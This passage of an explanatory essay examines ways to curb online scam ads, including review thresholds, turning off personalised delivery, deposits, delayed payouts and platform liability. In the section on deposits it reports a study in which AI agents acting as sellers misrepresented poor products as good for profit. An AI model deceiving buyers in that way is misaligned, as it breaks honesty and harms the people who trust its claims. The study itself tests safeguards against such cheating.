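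Acting at such low odds would inconvenience many honest businesses, since 49 in 50 ads with a 2% chance of fraud are legitimate. Each ad also needs a reviewer, but a $10 check raises the threshold only slightly, to about 2.1%, so it is still worth paying for in this example. A delay the day before Valentine's Day, however, can cost a florist far more than $71. Platforms could reduce the burden by checking new advertisers when they sign up, before they have a campaign to run, and by exempting those with a clean record from repeat holds.

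### Turning off personalised delivery for suspect ads

Ali and colleagues argue that platforms need rules for how they deliver ads as well as for which ads they allow. Once a problematic ad gets past review, the delivery system optimizes it like any other. Facebook says it demotes clickbait, but some users still see demoted content. The researchers suggest an "optimization vacuum", in which problematic ads could not reach users even after evading moderation.

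Taken literally, that amounts to blocking suspect ads. A milder version would let them run but stop the software from targeting the people most likely to respond. The auction would use each ad's average click rate instead of a separate prediction for each user.

In the earlier example, where a tenth of people were susceptible, this change alone makes the scam lose to the honest ad, because the scam's average click rate is 0.48%. To win, the scammer would have to bid about $2.08 a click, slightly more than the $2 a click was worth to the fake shop. With personalised delivery, he could reach the susceptible group for 33 cents a click.

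A scam that makes more per click than the honest ad could still outbid it, and would then reach everybody. But it would get about five clicks per 1,000 views instead of 30, and more of its viewers would be sceptics who might report it.

The platform would also have to limit the advertiser's own targeting. Ali and colleagues found that advertisers often used lookalike audiences, for which Facebook finds people who resemble those on a list the advertiser provides. A scammer could upload a list of past victims and have Facebook find similar people, even if the auction used average click rates.

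This would hurt an honest advertiser with a narrow market. A maker of left-handed scissors, for example, can outbid bigger firms only because the software finds left-handed people. If the auction assumed an average click rate, it might win no auctions. So the limit should apply only while the platform has real doubts about the advertiser, who should be able to end it by proving that the business exists. Even a temporary loss of personalised delivery could ruin a small firm's launch, but it does less damage than a wrongful ban.

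When a platform bans an ad for fraud, it could also delete the clicks on that ad from the data it uses to choose what people see next. This smaller step would not restrict any current advertiser. Those clicks would then no longer help the next scammer reach likely victims. The software would lose a little useful information, because some of the people who clicked would also have welcomed an honest investment ad. Nobody seems to have tested how much this or the average-rate rule would reduce losses. Meta already limits how it delivers housing ads under its legal settlement, which suggests that the engineering is feasible.

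### Deposits and delayed payments

A deposit lets the platform collect a penalty from a scammer who disappears. Reputation can't replace the deposit when a seller plans to leave. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises by 44% before they exit the market.

Lei and colleagues tested deposits on a simulated shopping site where AI agents played both buyers and sellers. A seller made $4 on a good product sold honestly and $6 on a poor one sold as good. In half the runs, only buyers' ratings discouraged lying. In the others, sellers could also back a claim of good quality with an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer paid $1 to challenge the claim and it proved false.

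A seller caught lying about a product ended up $2 worse off, so lying was the better choice only if buyers challenged fewer than one false claim in four. With deposits, the average number of misrepresented products sold per run fell from 45.8 to 14.0, even though total sales rose. Honest sellers benefited because buyers treated the deposit as a sign that the claim was true.

Deposits reduced misrepresentation less reliably in other conditions. When Lei and colleagues told sellers that a price war was squeezing their profits, misrepresented sales were about the same with deposits (8.0) as without (9.8). In every one of these stress tests, in which sellers could exchange messages, misrepresented sales stayed below ten even without deposits, down from 45.8. That drop suggests that details of the simulation matter as much as the deposit does. Each figure comes from only five runs. More reassuringly,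 Lei and colleagues report that an earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers also found less cheating with deposits.

Buyers in the simulation discovered a lie as soon as they received the product, and challenges were always decided correctly. Real fraud takes longer to discover and is harder to judge, so a deposit for ads would have to be large. The scam in the threshold example takes $3,750 a week from victims and might spend $1,000 on ads, leaving $2,750. If the platform catches half of such scams in time to keep the deposit, the deposit must exceed $5,500 to make the scam unprofitable.

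*A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025) proposes similar "veracity bonds" for online content. The paper notes that a truthful creator mainly loses the use of the money while it is locked up. It treats this as a modest cost, but the cost may not be modest for a small shop.

A shop that borrowed $5,500 at 20% a year for 90 days would pay about $270 in interest, more than half of its weekly profit from ads, and many new businesses couldn't borrow the money at all. The proposal also suggests that content with a larger bond could get more visibility. That would be a mistake in advertising, because a well-funded scammer who expected to escape detection could buy extra reach.

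A spending limit would make the deposit more affordable. If a new account could buy only 10,000 views in its first week, the scam would make about $275, and a deposit of $550 would be enough to deter it. Opening ten accounts wouldn't help the scammer, because each would need its own deposit. A scammer could still gain by stealing an honest shop's account, so the platform would need to return the deposit to owners who could show that somebody had hijacked their account.

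Delayed payouts work on the same principle. A payment company could hold a buyer's money until the parcel arrives, which would leave a fake shop with nothing. Honest shops would have to cover their costs while they wait for the money. One that sells 25 televisions a week, and pays its supplier $180 for each, would need $9,000 to cover a two-week delay. The method fails when a scam moves to a private chat and the victim sends cryptocurrency, because no payment company is involved that could hold the money.

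Platforms could delay payments to advertising agencies more easily. Meta pays its large Chinese partners a commission of roughly 10%, and in early 2025 it began paying less to those that brought in too many bad ads. According to Reuters reporting republished by The Pulitzer Prizes, the change doesn't appear to have altered many agencies' tactics. The cuts might have been too small, since an agency whose commission falls from 10% to 5% still makes $5,000 on $100,000 of scam ads. If Meta held the whole commission for 90 days and cancelled it for ads that proved fraudulent, the agency would make nothing from Meta on those ads, though it could still charge the scammers a fee.

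### Making platforms pay for losses

Platforms may have little financial reason to adopt these designs. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a platform that tells buyers which sellers to trust. In the model, a platform that always recognises good sellers earns the same whether it approves no bad sellers or some, as long as buyers still trust its ratings. An ad platform may have even less reason to be strict, because it also earns money from scammers' ads.

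Liability for victims' losses would change that calculation. In the threshold example, suppose that blocking a doubtful ad for a week costs the platform $100, because the ad that replaces it pays a little less. If the platform owes victims nothing, it gains only a better reputation from the block. If it has to repay their full $3,750 in losses, it saves money on average by blocking any ad with more than a 2.7% chance of being a scam.

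That is well below the 12% at which a week's block does more good than harm, because the platform now pays for victims' losses but not for those of an honest shop it blocks. This would hurt new and small businesses most, since they have the shortest records and look most like scammers. Full liability could therefore protect users by shutting out many of the firms that most need cheap advertising.

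Lawmakers could set the platform's share of the losses lower. In this example, a share of about 23% would raise its threshold to 12%, but the right share would vary by type of scam, and no law could match it closely. It would be simpler to make the platform pay for both kinds of mistake. If it owed $3,750 for a scam it let run and $500 to an honest shop it wrongly blocked, its threshold would be about 14%. Scammers would claim the $500 too, so the platform should pay only after the shop has proved it is real.
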